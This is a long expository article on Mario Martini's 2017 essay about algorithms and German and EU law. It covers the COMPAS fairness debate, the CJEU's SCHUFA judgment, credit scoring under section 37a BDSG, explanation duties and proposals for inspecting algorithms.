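# Mario Martini's 2017 essay "Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung"

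## The essay and its diagnosis, with the COMPAS risk score as its main example

*Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order") is a 2017 essay by the German public lawyer Mario Martini. It deals with programs that help decide who gets a loan, which news someone reads or how dangerous an offender is. Martini argues that such programs are often opaque and can discriminate, and he sketches about a dozen legal remedies, including a duty to label the software and liability without fault. The essay opened the 3 November 2017 issue of the German law journal JuristenZeitung. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was already law but did not apply until 25 May 2018, so Martini was commenting on rules not yet tested in practice.

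At the time, Martini held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. He had earned his doctorate in Mainz in 2000 with a thesis on environmental law. His habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German academics for a chair, was on the economic analysis of public law. He also sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission, according to the profile *Prof. Mario Martini* from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where he has taught since 2024.

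The essay came out of a research project on the control of algorithms in the "Internet of Things", funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. Martini presents it as a summary of interim findings and announces a monograph, which appeared in 2019. Because it is a summary, he deals with three risks in a few pages and then makes a long series of proposals, many only a paragraph or two long.

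### Three risks

Martini begins with power over markets and opinion. The better a company such as Amazon predicts what its customers want, the more customers it attracts, and their data improve the predictions. Such predictions can draw on more than past purchases, and Martini cites research that inferred people's inclinations from Facebook likes and even from the rhythm of their typing. He fears that, in the worst case, dominant firms can keep newcomers out of the market, watch people closely and steer public debate. His evidence that they can steer debate is thin. He refers to rumours about Facebook's role in the American election campaign, and his footnote concerns a suspicion that the company had held back conservative stories from its list of trending topics.

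The remedy he proposes here applies to news aggregators, services such as Google News or Facebook's news feed that collect and rank reports automatically. Aggregators above a certain size would have to tell the public how they select and rank the news. They would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a business tie that gives them a reason to push certain content down, or face a fine. Martini opposes requiring them to carry a diverse range of content as well. He argues that people use an aggregator because it selects by their preferences, and that a duty to show the whole spectrum of opinion would defeat that purpose. Germany's federal states adopted a disclosure duty of this kind in the Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, whose section 93 requires large intermediaries to publish their main criteria for selecting and presenting content. The essay offers no remedy for the other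 half of the risk, the barriers that keep competitors out of the market.

The next risk, opacity, has two causes. The first is secrecy. Commercial software is proprietary, so the people it affects cannot see the data, criteria or weights that anyone would need to check whether a decision was lawful. Publishing the code would help, but mainly experts, since Martini concedes that the average consumer cannot read even open-source programs. The second cause is that learning systems derive their decision rules from training data instead of having a programmer write them, and may keep changing those rules in use. With a neural network, a model whose output depends on countless weighted connections, even the developers often cannot say why it reached a result. Reading the source code helps little here because it does not contain the decision patterns.

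Martini gives the most space to discrimination. He writes that models reflect the aims of the people who build them, usually a firm's commercial aims rather than the community's values. A program then finds in past data that members of some group behave in a certain way more often than others, and it assigns the group's probability to each new person who shares the group's features. This requires only a correlation, not a causal link. Martini illustrates the difference with teenagers, who eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, though it does not follow that chocolate causes acne. As a result, people can get worse loan terms because of their address or miss out on an interview because of their first name. Such decisions can also reinforce the inequality from which the program learned.

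The point about causation is weaker than it looks, because a lender who only wants to know who will repay can rely on a correlation as long as it holds. The better objection is that it may be unjust to make a person answer for what similar people have done. Martini, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Automatisch erlaubt?*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, point out that criminal sentencing in Germany depends on personal culpability, so a parent's criminal record or divorce must not count against a defendant, whatever its statistical value.

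Martini's sources do not always support his examples. He writes that an online shop can quote an Apple user a different price for the same product. The newspaper article he cites, about the travel site Orbitz, had a headline about steering Mac users to pricier hotels, which is a different practice. This loose sourcing matters more in his main example, the COMPAS risk score.

### COMPAS: the claim and the data

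COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a program by the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Martini writes that Wisconsin uses it partly in the hope of countering ethnic prejudice, but that it has had the opposite effect. He writes that Black people receive a risk estimate clearly above their actual rate of reoffending, and that the gap between forecast and reality is twice as large for them as for white people.

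Martini's source is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the American newsroom ProPublica. The COMPAS score is based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Examples include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take drugs. Race is not among the questions. Northpointe gave the journalists the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, so the obstacle they met was secrecy, regardless of how complex the model was.

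The investigation also covers Wisconsin, where the corrections department had introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and judges saw the scores at sentencing. One judge threw out a plea deal for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but the judge, after looking at the risk scores, imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that term initially if he had not had COMPAS.

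The statistics, however, come from Broward County in Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched them with court and jail records. A reoffender was anyone with a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 and above as "higher risk". Their counts for the two largest groups give this picture:

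| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Had a higher-risk score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Higher-risk score among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk score among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

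The doubling is in the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who had received a higher-risk score. Martini instead compares the forecast for a whole group with that group's actual record. The counts permit only a rough test of this comparison, because a COMPAS score is a rank and not a percentage. Among Black defendants, the share with a higher-risk score exceeded the share who reoffended by 7.4 percentage points. Among white defendants, it fell short by 4.6 points. This gives some support to the claim that the tool overstated the risk of Black defendants, but none to a gap of twice the size. The essay also omits that the errors for white defendants ran in the opposite direction. ProPublica may have encouraged the misreading, since it wrote in its own summary that Black defendants were often predicted to be at higher risk "than they actually were".

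Kolleck and Orwat (2020) make the same mistake as Martini in *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, a background paper from the German parliament's office of technology assessment. They write in their summary that 45% of the Black people in the high-risk group stayed law-abiding, against 24% of the white people. Those are roughly the false positive rates. The actual shares of the high-risk group who stayed law-abiding were 37% for Black people and 41% for white people, so the order was the reverse.

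### Two measures of fairness that exclude each other

Northpointe rejected the analysis, replying that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. ProPublica had tested for error rate balance, which requires false positive rates and false negative rates each to be equal across the two groups. Northpointe tested for predictive parity, which requires people with a high-risk label to reoffend equally often in both groups, and showed that COMPAS met this standard at the relevant thresholds. There is a good reason to use this standard, since a judge sees the score before anyone knows who will reoffend and needs to know what it means. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires each score to go with the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and found that COMPAS met that too. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises Northpointe's reply together with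 other criticism.

Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University had already shown in the first version of her paper (2016) that the two sides were asking for things that cannot go together. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Then

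FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 50%, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. The tool flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. These 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so 500 people are flagged, 200 of them wrongly. Since 500 people will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40%. In a second group of 1,000, the base rate is 40% and everything else is the same. The tool flags 240 of the 400 people who will reoffend, so 400 people are flagged, 160 of them wrongly. Since 600 people will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 26.7%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in the first.

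In Broward County the base rates were 51% and 39%. Entering these into the formula with the PPV (0.61) and FNR (0.37) for all defendants in the sample gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The observed rates were 45% and 23%. Any tool with this same PPV and FNR for both groups would therefore have produced most of the difference that made the headlines.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express a probability. If such a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. If p is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend), x is the average score of those who do not reoffend, and y is the average score of those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p. Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if x is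 0 and y is 1, which means the prediction is perfect.

Martini uses the doubled false positive rate, the essay's strongest number, as evidence that prejudice has entered the software. The number does not show this by itself, though it does not rule it out either. Chouldechova also shows that if a court attaches an extra penalty to a higher-risk score, the average difference in punishment between two groups of people who do not reoffend equals that penalty times the difference in their false positive rates. With the Broward figures, a rule that added one year for a higher-risk score would give Black defendants who do not reoffend sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants who do not reoffend. She concludes that in some uses it is right to balance the error rates and accept a score that no longer means the same for everyone. The mathematics shows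 that a legal order cannot have both balanced error rates and a score with the same meaning for everyone, but which one it should demand is a question of values.

The base rates are open to doubt because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate the difference between the groups. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score.

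The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS without settling any of this. In August 2013 a judge had sentenced Eric Loomis, who was charged with driving a stolen car and fleeing from the police, to eight years and six months, citing the COMPAS finding that he was a high risk to the community. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process. In State v. Loomis (July 2016) the court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Each report that contains a score must also warn the judge of its limits, including the secrecy of the method and the doubts about its treatment of minorities. Martini mentions neither the judgment nor the first version of Chouldechova's paper, although both were more than a year old when his essay appeared.

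Martini corrected this in a 2020 study with colleagues. They claim only that COMPAS produces false positives more often for non-white minorities, report the company's reply, and explain that the statistical standards of fairness are not fully compatible. They also give a better argument against using such a tool in a German court, which holds whatever its error rates. The constitution requires the state to make its decisions traceable, so a company that sells software for judges to use cannot insist on keeping the essentials secret.

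The figures cover scores from 2013 and 2014 in one Florida county, so they can't be used to judge how accurate risk tools are today.

### Why the law has to step in, and how far

Martini does not believe that people can avoid these risks by being careful, partly because hardly anyone understands the systems and partly because people lack the will to protect themselves. They value control over their personal data, which German constitutional law protects as the right to informational self-determination, yet they agree to pages of unread consent terms. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and Martini cites an experiment that tested whether 3,000 students would put pizza before privacy. He explains the behaviour economically. Reading the terms and taking precautions take time, while the service is useful at once, so when in doubt people choose convenience.

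Even if the same behaviour shows that people do not care much about privacy, Martini argues that the choice is not only their own affair, because what individuals do with their data affects society. He therefore wants the law to treat data protection as a collective good too. His account of discrimination provides a reason that he does not spell out here. If a program judges each person by what it has learned about similar people, one customer's disclosures help to set another customer's score. He wants the state to subject consent terms to stricter legal review instead of leaving the check to each user. He considers Article 7 of the GDPR, on the conditions for valid consent, a first step that does not go far enough.

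This account fits shops and news feeds better than it fits COMPAS. Defendants do not trade privacy for convenience, and Kolleck and Orwat note that the people COMPAS assessed could not opt out. The privacy paradox therefore does not explain such cases, and the argument for regulation has to rest on opacity and the seriousness of the decision.

Martini groups his remedies by when they take effect. Before a program goes into use, he proposes duties to label it and to give reasons for its results, state inspection of the most sensitive software, and a broader equal treatment law. During use, operators would manage the risks, keep logs and run control algorithms, which search a system's results for signs of discrimination. Whoever writes a control algorithm must first choose between the fairness measures that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about. Afterwards, claimants would face an easier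 burden of proof, strict liability would apply in especially dangerous fields, and competitors and consumer associations could sue. Self-regulation forms a separate group. A government commission, ideally made up of elected representatives of different groups, would draw up a code of conduct, and companies would have to declare publicly whether they follow it and, if not, why. Most of the heavier duties would apply only to "personality-sensitive" applications, those that seriously affect a person's rights or chances in life. Martini leaves it to the legislator to decide which applications these are, so the reach of nearly the whole programme remains open.

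Martini admits that fears of abuse were at the time more widespread than actual violations of the law, and he argues that legislators should not act out of fear alone. He opposes a general ban on algorithms, comparing them with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which also carry both risks and benefits. He also opposes a general duty to publish source code, because it would expose trade secrets and explain little about learning systems. He prefers European rules to German ones, since EU data protection law leaves national legislators little freedom.

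Martini's last limit is the most doubtful. He wants the burden of regulation to match a company's size and means, so that start-ups have room to innovate, but harm does not depend on the size of the supplier. A professor of statistics and the head of a county corrections programme founded Northpointe in 1989, and their product reached sentencing judges across Wisconsin. Martini partly addresses this problem in his discussion of the code of conduct, where he also wants to consider the reach of a company's product and how easily its business can grow. For the other duties, he does not say whether the firm's size or the stakes should determine the burden when a small firm sells software for high-stakes decisions.

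## A refused loan: scoring, labelling and the duty to give reasons

As an example for credit, Martini writes that someone who lives in Berlin-Neukölln or near the main station in Mainz must expect worse terms than an equally well-off person in Berlin-Charlottenburg. The titles in his footnote all concern prices on the internet, not loans, but German law did allow lenders to consider addresses. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) regulated scoring, the calculation of a number that predicts a person's behaviour. It permitted the use of address data as long as the address was not the only input and the company notified the person beforehand.

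Suppose a woman in Neukölln applied for a loan in 2018. The bank bought her score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The score reflected how similar people had behaved. A bank employee looked at it and turned her down. Her rights depend on whether the employee made the decision or the score determined it.

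### Whether a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Martini reads the article as expressing the principle that people must not become mere objects of decisions made by software. But he considers its scope narrow, because it covers only decisions made without any human influence. In his view, a credit score only prepares a decision, so the article does not protect a loan applicant when an employee is involved in the decision.

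Martini modified this position slightly in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), an expert opinion for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations that builds on the essay. He accepts there that Article 22 still applies if an employee merely signs off the software's output.

In a footnote, Martini also concluded that section 31 BDSG was contrary to EU law. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR allows national law to authorise automated decisions, but it cannot support a national law on scoring if scoring is not a decision. He argued that the GDPR's provision on tasks in the public interest cannot support one either. He conceded that scoring is useful to the economy, but if that were enough, companies could justify almost any use of data in the same way.

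The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the first claim in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. A woman identified only as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse refused to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

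Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The CJEU assessed the effects using the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

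The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. Martini had seen a gap too, but he thought only the legislator could close it, while the judges closed much of it by interpretation. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, whereas Martini had described it as a right of defence.

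Part of his reading still holds. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", and its reasoning about the gap concerns cases with an agency, a lender and an applicant. If a bank calculates its own score and an employee actually weighs it against other information, the score may still count only as preparation for the decision. For the woman in Neukölln, the practical test would be how often the bank's employees approve a loan despite a poor score.

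### From section 31 to section 37a

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was valid. That court had considered the same argument as Martini, that Germany has no power to regulate scoring in this way if a score is not a decision. Since a score can be a decision, Germany can in principle rely on Article 22(2)(b). But the CJEU held that national law must contain safeguards for the people affected and respect the GDPR's general requirements for processing data. National law may not add its own rules on when consent, a contract or a company's legitimate interests make processing lawful. The Wiesbaden court also doubted section 31 because the section regulated only the use of a score and not its calculation. Martini's doubts about section 31 rested on the premise that a score is not a decision, but there were still grounds for doubt after the CJEU rejected that premise.

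German legislators then replaced the section. A new scoring rule was one of the main points of a bill of March 2024, according to Thüsing's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, but the bill did not become law. A later version of the rule passed as part of a consumer credit act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Since 20 November 2026, section 37a BDSG has allowed automated decisions based on scores, provided that the scores are not calculated from prohibited data. These include age, sex, name, address, activity on social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

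According to the official reasons in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the old section took too little account of the risk of discrimination through address data. The word "exclusively" also let companies get around the ban by combining the address with some other relevant factor. Under the new section, an address in Neukölln may not count against the applicant at all in a score that determines the loan decision, although other permitted data may still correlate with where people live.

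Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital sector, particularly criticised the absolute ban on address data. In its entry in the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am Entwurf eines ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatengesetzes* (2024), it also complains that the earlier draft of section 37a clearly exceeded the powers Article 22(2)(b) gives national legislators. Martini had raised the same kind of objection to section 31.

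The German data protection authorities avoid this problem by reading the new section narrowly. Under their joint resolution of 26 November, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. A national rule that went further and laid down which data companies may lawfully process would breach EU law. For other scores, companies must consider the reasons behind the list of prohibited data when they weigh interests or assess whether the processing is necessary. So where an employee genuinely decides, using the address is not automatically prohibited. For such decisions, Martini's argument about the limits of national power still holds.

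Consent is another way around the ban. In the parliamentary committee, the AfD objected that applicants would agree to the use of more data to get better terms, according to the Bundestag's report. Section 37a does not change the exceptions for consent and contracts. The authorities' resolution discusses legitimate interests, contracts and legal obligations, but not consent. If people accept terms as readily as Martini believes, some lenders may be able to use the address again by getting applicants' consent.

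Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would reword the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Datenschutzkonferenz still treated the existing prohibition as the law in force on 26 November 2026, so the proposal had evidently not taken effect by then.

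### A symbol on the loan form

Martini proposed two remedies for cases that Article 22 does not cover. The first is a label telling people that an algorithm was involved, since they can't contest an algorithmic decision without knowing this. The GDPR requires companies to disclose it only for automated decisions. Martini wanted to extend the duty to all algorithmic procedures in personality-sensitive fields, including those in which a human makes the final decision. Companies would have to use symbols that people understand at a glance, because people would not read another paragraph in the privacy notice.

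In the 2019 opinion, Martini drafted an amendment to the GDPR that would require the label as well as meaningful information about the logic, scope and intended effects of the procedure. He also suggested a traffic-light scale, similar to energy efficiency classes, to show how strongly a system affects fundamental rights.

Martini reports mostly favourable reactions. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018), Busch endorsed both the wider duty and the symbols. Schweighofer, Sorge and co-authors agreed in a 2018 study that the duty should be wider, but were critical about what a label should contain.

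Their doubt is justified in the case of the loan. If most lenders use scores, a symbol on every form does not help an applicant choose between lenders. The traffic light would probably be red for all of them, because its colour depends on how sensitive the use is, not on how well the program works. A label that separated good scoring programs from bad ones would be more useful, but someone would first have to test the software.

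EU law has since adopted the wider duty, but not the symbol. Article 26(11) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to tell the people concerned that the system is being used, even if it only assists a human decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

### The package leaflet

The second remedy is a duty to give reasons, which Martini models on the leaflet in medicine packages and calls a "digital package leaflet". Along with the result, the provider would have to explain in simple terms the comparison groups, parameters and principles that guided the individual decision. The provider should normally also show which personal data it used, so that the person affected can correct mistakes. The source code would stay secret. Ideally, the software would write the explanation itself.

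Martini gives no sample. The following leaflet is an illustration with invented details, for an application made while lenders could still use addresses:

> *Illustration*
>
> We have refused your application for a loan of €5,000. A credit agency's program estimated a 91% probability that you will repay. We lend only at 93% or above. The program used these data: your address in Berlin-Neukölln, one current account opened in 2015, one credit card opened in 2017, two loan applications in the past year, and no unpaid debts. Please tell us if any of this is wrong. The program compared you with earlier borrowers who had similar accounts and payment records and lived in areas where people missed payments about as often as in yours. The parameters with the most influence were, in descending order, your payment record, your recent loan applications, your address and the age of your accounts. The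 program assumes that you will repay as often as the borrowers most similar to you. A good value on one parameter can make up for a poor one on another. One of our employees saw the estimate and followed it.

The applicant can use this leaflet to spot a wrong entry and to see that her address was a factor, but she cannot tell from it whether her address changed the outcome.

A technical objection is that providers using neural networks may be unable to give such reasons, because even the developers often cannot explain the results. Martini replies that technical difficulty does not necessarily make the duty legally impossible, and points to early attempts to trace a network's output back to its causes. The depth of the reasons should depend on how much the decision threatens the person's rights and how likely it is to discriminate. This leaves open what should happen if a provider cannot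 meet the standard. The duty is effective only if such a provider must use a simpler model for these decisions.

One legal objection is that a duty to give reasons restricts freedom of contract, since a private lender can ordinarily refuse a customer without saying why. Martini modelled his proposal on the rule that public authorities must normally justify their decisions. In the 2019 opinion, he acknowledges that the duty would be a change of paradigm. Even the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), Germany's main anti-discrimination law for private parties, does not strictly require reasons. He therefore bases the duty only on risks peculiar to algorithms, which make different and sometimes surprising mistakes and recognise correlations but not causes. He considers the duty appropriate where such a risk materialises and the decision is sensitive for fundamental rights, citing a 2018 article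 by Hoeren and Niehoff in support.

The narrower version has two weaknesses. The lack of a causal link is not in itself a mistake if the lender only wants to predict repayment. And if the duty arises only where an error has occurred, the applicant needs the explanation to find out whether she is entitled to it. The gap the CJEU identified provides a stronger justification. A bank employee who made the decision themselves could at least explain the refusal if asked, but one who follows a purchased score usually cannot. A duty on the agency restores the information that is lost when the two companies divide the work.

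Even where the duty to give reasons applies, Martini says the reasons must not reveal trade secrets, such as the source code, or personal data about people in the comparison group. Busch agreed with these limits, according to the opinion.

### What applicants can now demand

In 2019 Martini thought that the GDPR contained no general duty to explain individual decisions. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation of a decision reached after an "assessment", which he took to mean that a company owes an explanation only after the person has put forward her point of view. In any case, the preamble cannot create duties that the articles do not contain.

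The CJEU took a different view in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The judges held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. People need this explanation to put forward their point of view and contest the decision, which reverses the order Martini had assumed.

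Disclosing a formula does not satisfy the right, because few people would understand it. The judges suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This partly answers the objection about neural networks, because the agency can run the program again, changing only the address, without looking inside the network. If the estimate rises from 91% in Neukölln to 94% in Charlottenburg, the applicant lost the loan because of her address. But the comparison does not show whether it was fair to count the address. If several changes would each have led to approval, the agency can also choose which one to mention.

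If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. In the essay, Martini similarly wanted to reserve access to the source code for authorities and courts, if necessary in an in camera procedure, in which they examine secret material without showing it to the other party.

Section 37a BDSG is more specific and requires whoever calculates a score to disclose, on request, the items listed in the table. The official reasons in the Deutscher Bundestag's report suggest using a Gini coefficient to convey how informative a score is. In credit scoring, this measures how well a model separates people who repay from people who default. If A is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, the coefficient is 2A − 1. A value of 0.6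 means that the person who repays has the better score in 80% of such pairs. Few applicants will understand this without help, and the coefficient describes the model as a whole, whereas the legal duty concerns the individual score. The official reasons also suggest comparing the score with those of other parts of the population, which is easier to follow.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to Martini's concern with human decisions that rest on software. It gives a person a right to an explanation for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence for automated decisions. Under the 2024 text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November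 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to which the article is tied.

| | When the person receives it | Who must provide it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martini's leaflet | With the result | The provider of the service | Comparison groups, parameters, guiding principles, personal data used |
| Article 15 GDPR | On request, for automated decisions | The company responsible, which can be the credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
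| Section 37a BDSG | On request | Whoever calculates the score | Data and criteria, weight of the most influential ones, how informative the score is, the score and its recipients |
| Article 86 AI Act | On request, even if a human decided | The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Applicants are now entitled to most of the information Martini wanted to put in the leaflet, but only if they ask for it. How much detail a credit agency must give them is still in dispute. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Court of Justice had set aside rulings on the information SCHUFA gives about its score, and that four cases must go back to court in Dresden.

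Section 37a also gives applicants the right to state their view, contest the decision and have a human decide. The cost estimate in the Deutscher Bundestag's report assumes about 20,000 such challenges a year. It also assumes that companies will spend 15 minutes on each, including finding the data and writing the reply, which is enough time to correct a wrong entry but hardly enough to question the model behind the score.

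Martini would rather have a supervisory authority check whether a model's assumptions are valid than leave this to individuals, since the authority has the expertise to judge which data and conclusions are permissible. In the 2019 opinion, he discusses a program that infers from slow mouse movements that a customer is dissatisfied, when the person may simply be tired. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed letting people challenge unreliable inferences of this kind. Martini answers that nobody has a right to be seen by others in a particular way, and that an enforceable right to sound inferences would conflict with trade secrets and the company's freedom to decide.

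## Inspecting algorithms before and during use: from the essay to the 2019 book and the AI Act

Martini wanted an authority to examine the most sensitive software both before anyone uses it and while it is running. He also proposed a code of conduct, because the state has few inspectors and companies know their own systems better.

### Inspection before use

The inspection before use is called an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the organisations that inspect cars in Germany. The comparison predates the essay. Martini's footnote cites a Handelsblatt article of August 2017 with almost the same title and an earlier article of his own. Martini argues that individuals can neither understand nor control the software that affects their place in society, so someone with the necessary knowledge should check it on behalf of everyone.

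The inspectors would check the code of programs that follow fixed rules and whether programs use their data correctly. For learning systems, they would also check whether the training met standard requirements. The code of such a system does not contain its decision rules, so they would examine what the system learned from instead. Martini compares this to bringing up a child on regulated input.

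Martini does not say what the standards would require. A company can follow a training procedure exactly and still produce a program that disadvantages women, because the records it used reflect earlier decisions against women. In the 2019 opinion, he suggests standardised training data and limits on the contexts in which companies may use certain key data. Even with these measures, an inspector would also have to test the finished program's results.

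Public bodies would generally have to submit all their software to inspection. Private companies would have to do so only for especially sensitive uses or where serious harm threatens other important interests. In the opinion, Martini explains that this difference has a constitutional basis, because fundamental rights bind the state directly, whereas a company can usually invoke them against regulation. In the essay's conclusion, he recommends effective official checks only as far as they are technically feasible.

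### Duties while the program is running

Inspection before use is not enough because updates change software and a learning system may change itself. A court ruling against a discriminatory program may become final two years after the violation, and Martini points out that by then one can infer little from it about the program in use. He therefore wants operators of sensitive learning systems to check them continuously, and authorities to be able to examine the training environment, the test data and the results.

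One tool for this is the control algorithm, which searches for signs of discrimination and identifies the factors that carry the most weight in a program's decisions. It can identify these factors without access to the code. Martini gives no example, but invented figures can show the principle.

Suppose a lender's program approves 240 of 400 men (60%) and 180 of 400 women (45%). If the true approval rates were equal, the difference between samples of this size would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The 15-point gap is more than four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 men and 20 women, the standard error would be about 16 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

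The control algorithm then looks for the cause. Say the program approves 70% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, regardless of sex. If 300 of the men and 150 of the women have high incomes, these rates produce exactly the 240 approvals for men and 180 for women. The program used income, and sex had no effect of its own. Whether the lender may use income this way despite the result for women is a legal question.

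The test is also difficult to run because it requires data on who belongs to which group. Lenders often know an applicant's sex but rarely their ethnic origin, and the GDPR restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin. Martini does not discuss this conflict in the essay. Article 10(5) of the AI Act now allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

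Control algorithms find errors after they have occurred. Martini also wants operators to anticipate errors through a risk assessment and a risk management system. The assessment would state which protected interests the software endangers and what safeguards exist. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for risky data processing, but Martini considers it too narrow because it essentially covers only the protection of personal data. Companies also do not have to publish it. He wants the assessment published so that people can decide whether to expose themselves to the risk. This helps with an app they can do without, but, like a label on every form, it does little for a loan applicant.

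The risk management system would run while the algorithm is in use. If a decision drew on especially sensitive data, such as sexual orientation, or if the risk of indirect discrimination was high, the system could refer the decision to a human for review. Martini concedes that both duties take resources and asks legislators to strike a reasonable balance between economic interests and personality rights.

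Martini is more worried about the cost of logging. Without a record of how the program ran, which parameters it used and what it learned, nobody can later prove or disprove a violation. The GDPR's record of processing activities contains only basic information, such as contact details and purposes. But comprehensive logs of a distributed or learning system can be extremely expensive to keep and evaluate. He therefore wants the duty to keep logs to depend on how sensitive the application is and how far the business can scale, with exceptions for hardship.

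### A code that companies must answer to

Martini has a low opinion of voluntary commitments in the digital economy. He writes that companies often use them as a fig leaf, and cites the European Commission's attempts to get Facebook to deal properly with racist and defamatory posts. But he wants to use what companies know about their own systems, and expects them to accept rules more readily if they are involved early.

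Martini's model is section 161 of the German Stock Corporation Act, which requires listed companies to declare every year whether they follow the recommendations of the Corporate Governance Code and to explain any departures. Companies must make this declaration even though the code itself is not law. Providers of especially sensitive software would make the same kind of declaration about an "Algorithmic Responsibility Code". Providers that made a false declaration could lose customers, and Martini also suggests fines and an extension of unfair competition law.

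The comparison is imperfect because shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a company's explanation, but people assessed by a program often cannot opt out. A company could also openly decline to follow an important recommendation and still comply with the law. The fines would punish false statements about the software, not the harm it does. The code can therefore supplement binding duties but not replace them.

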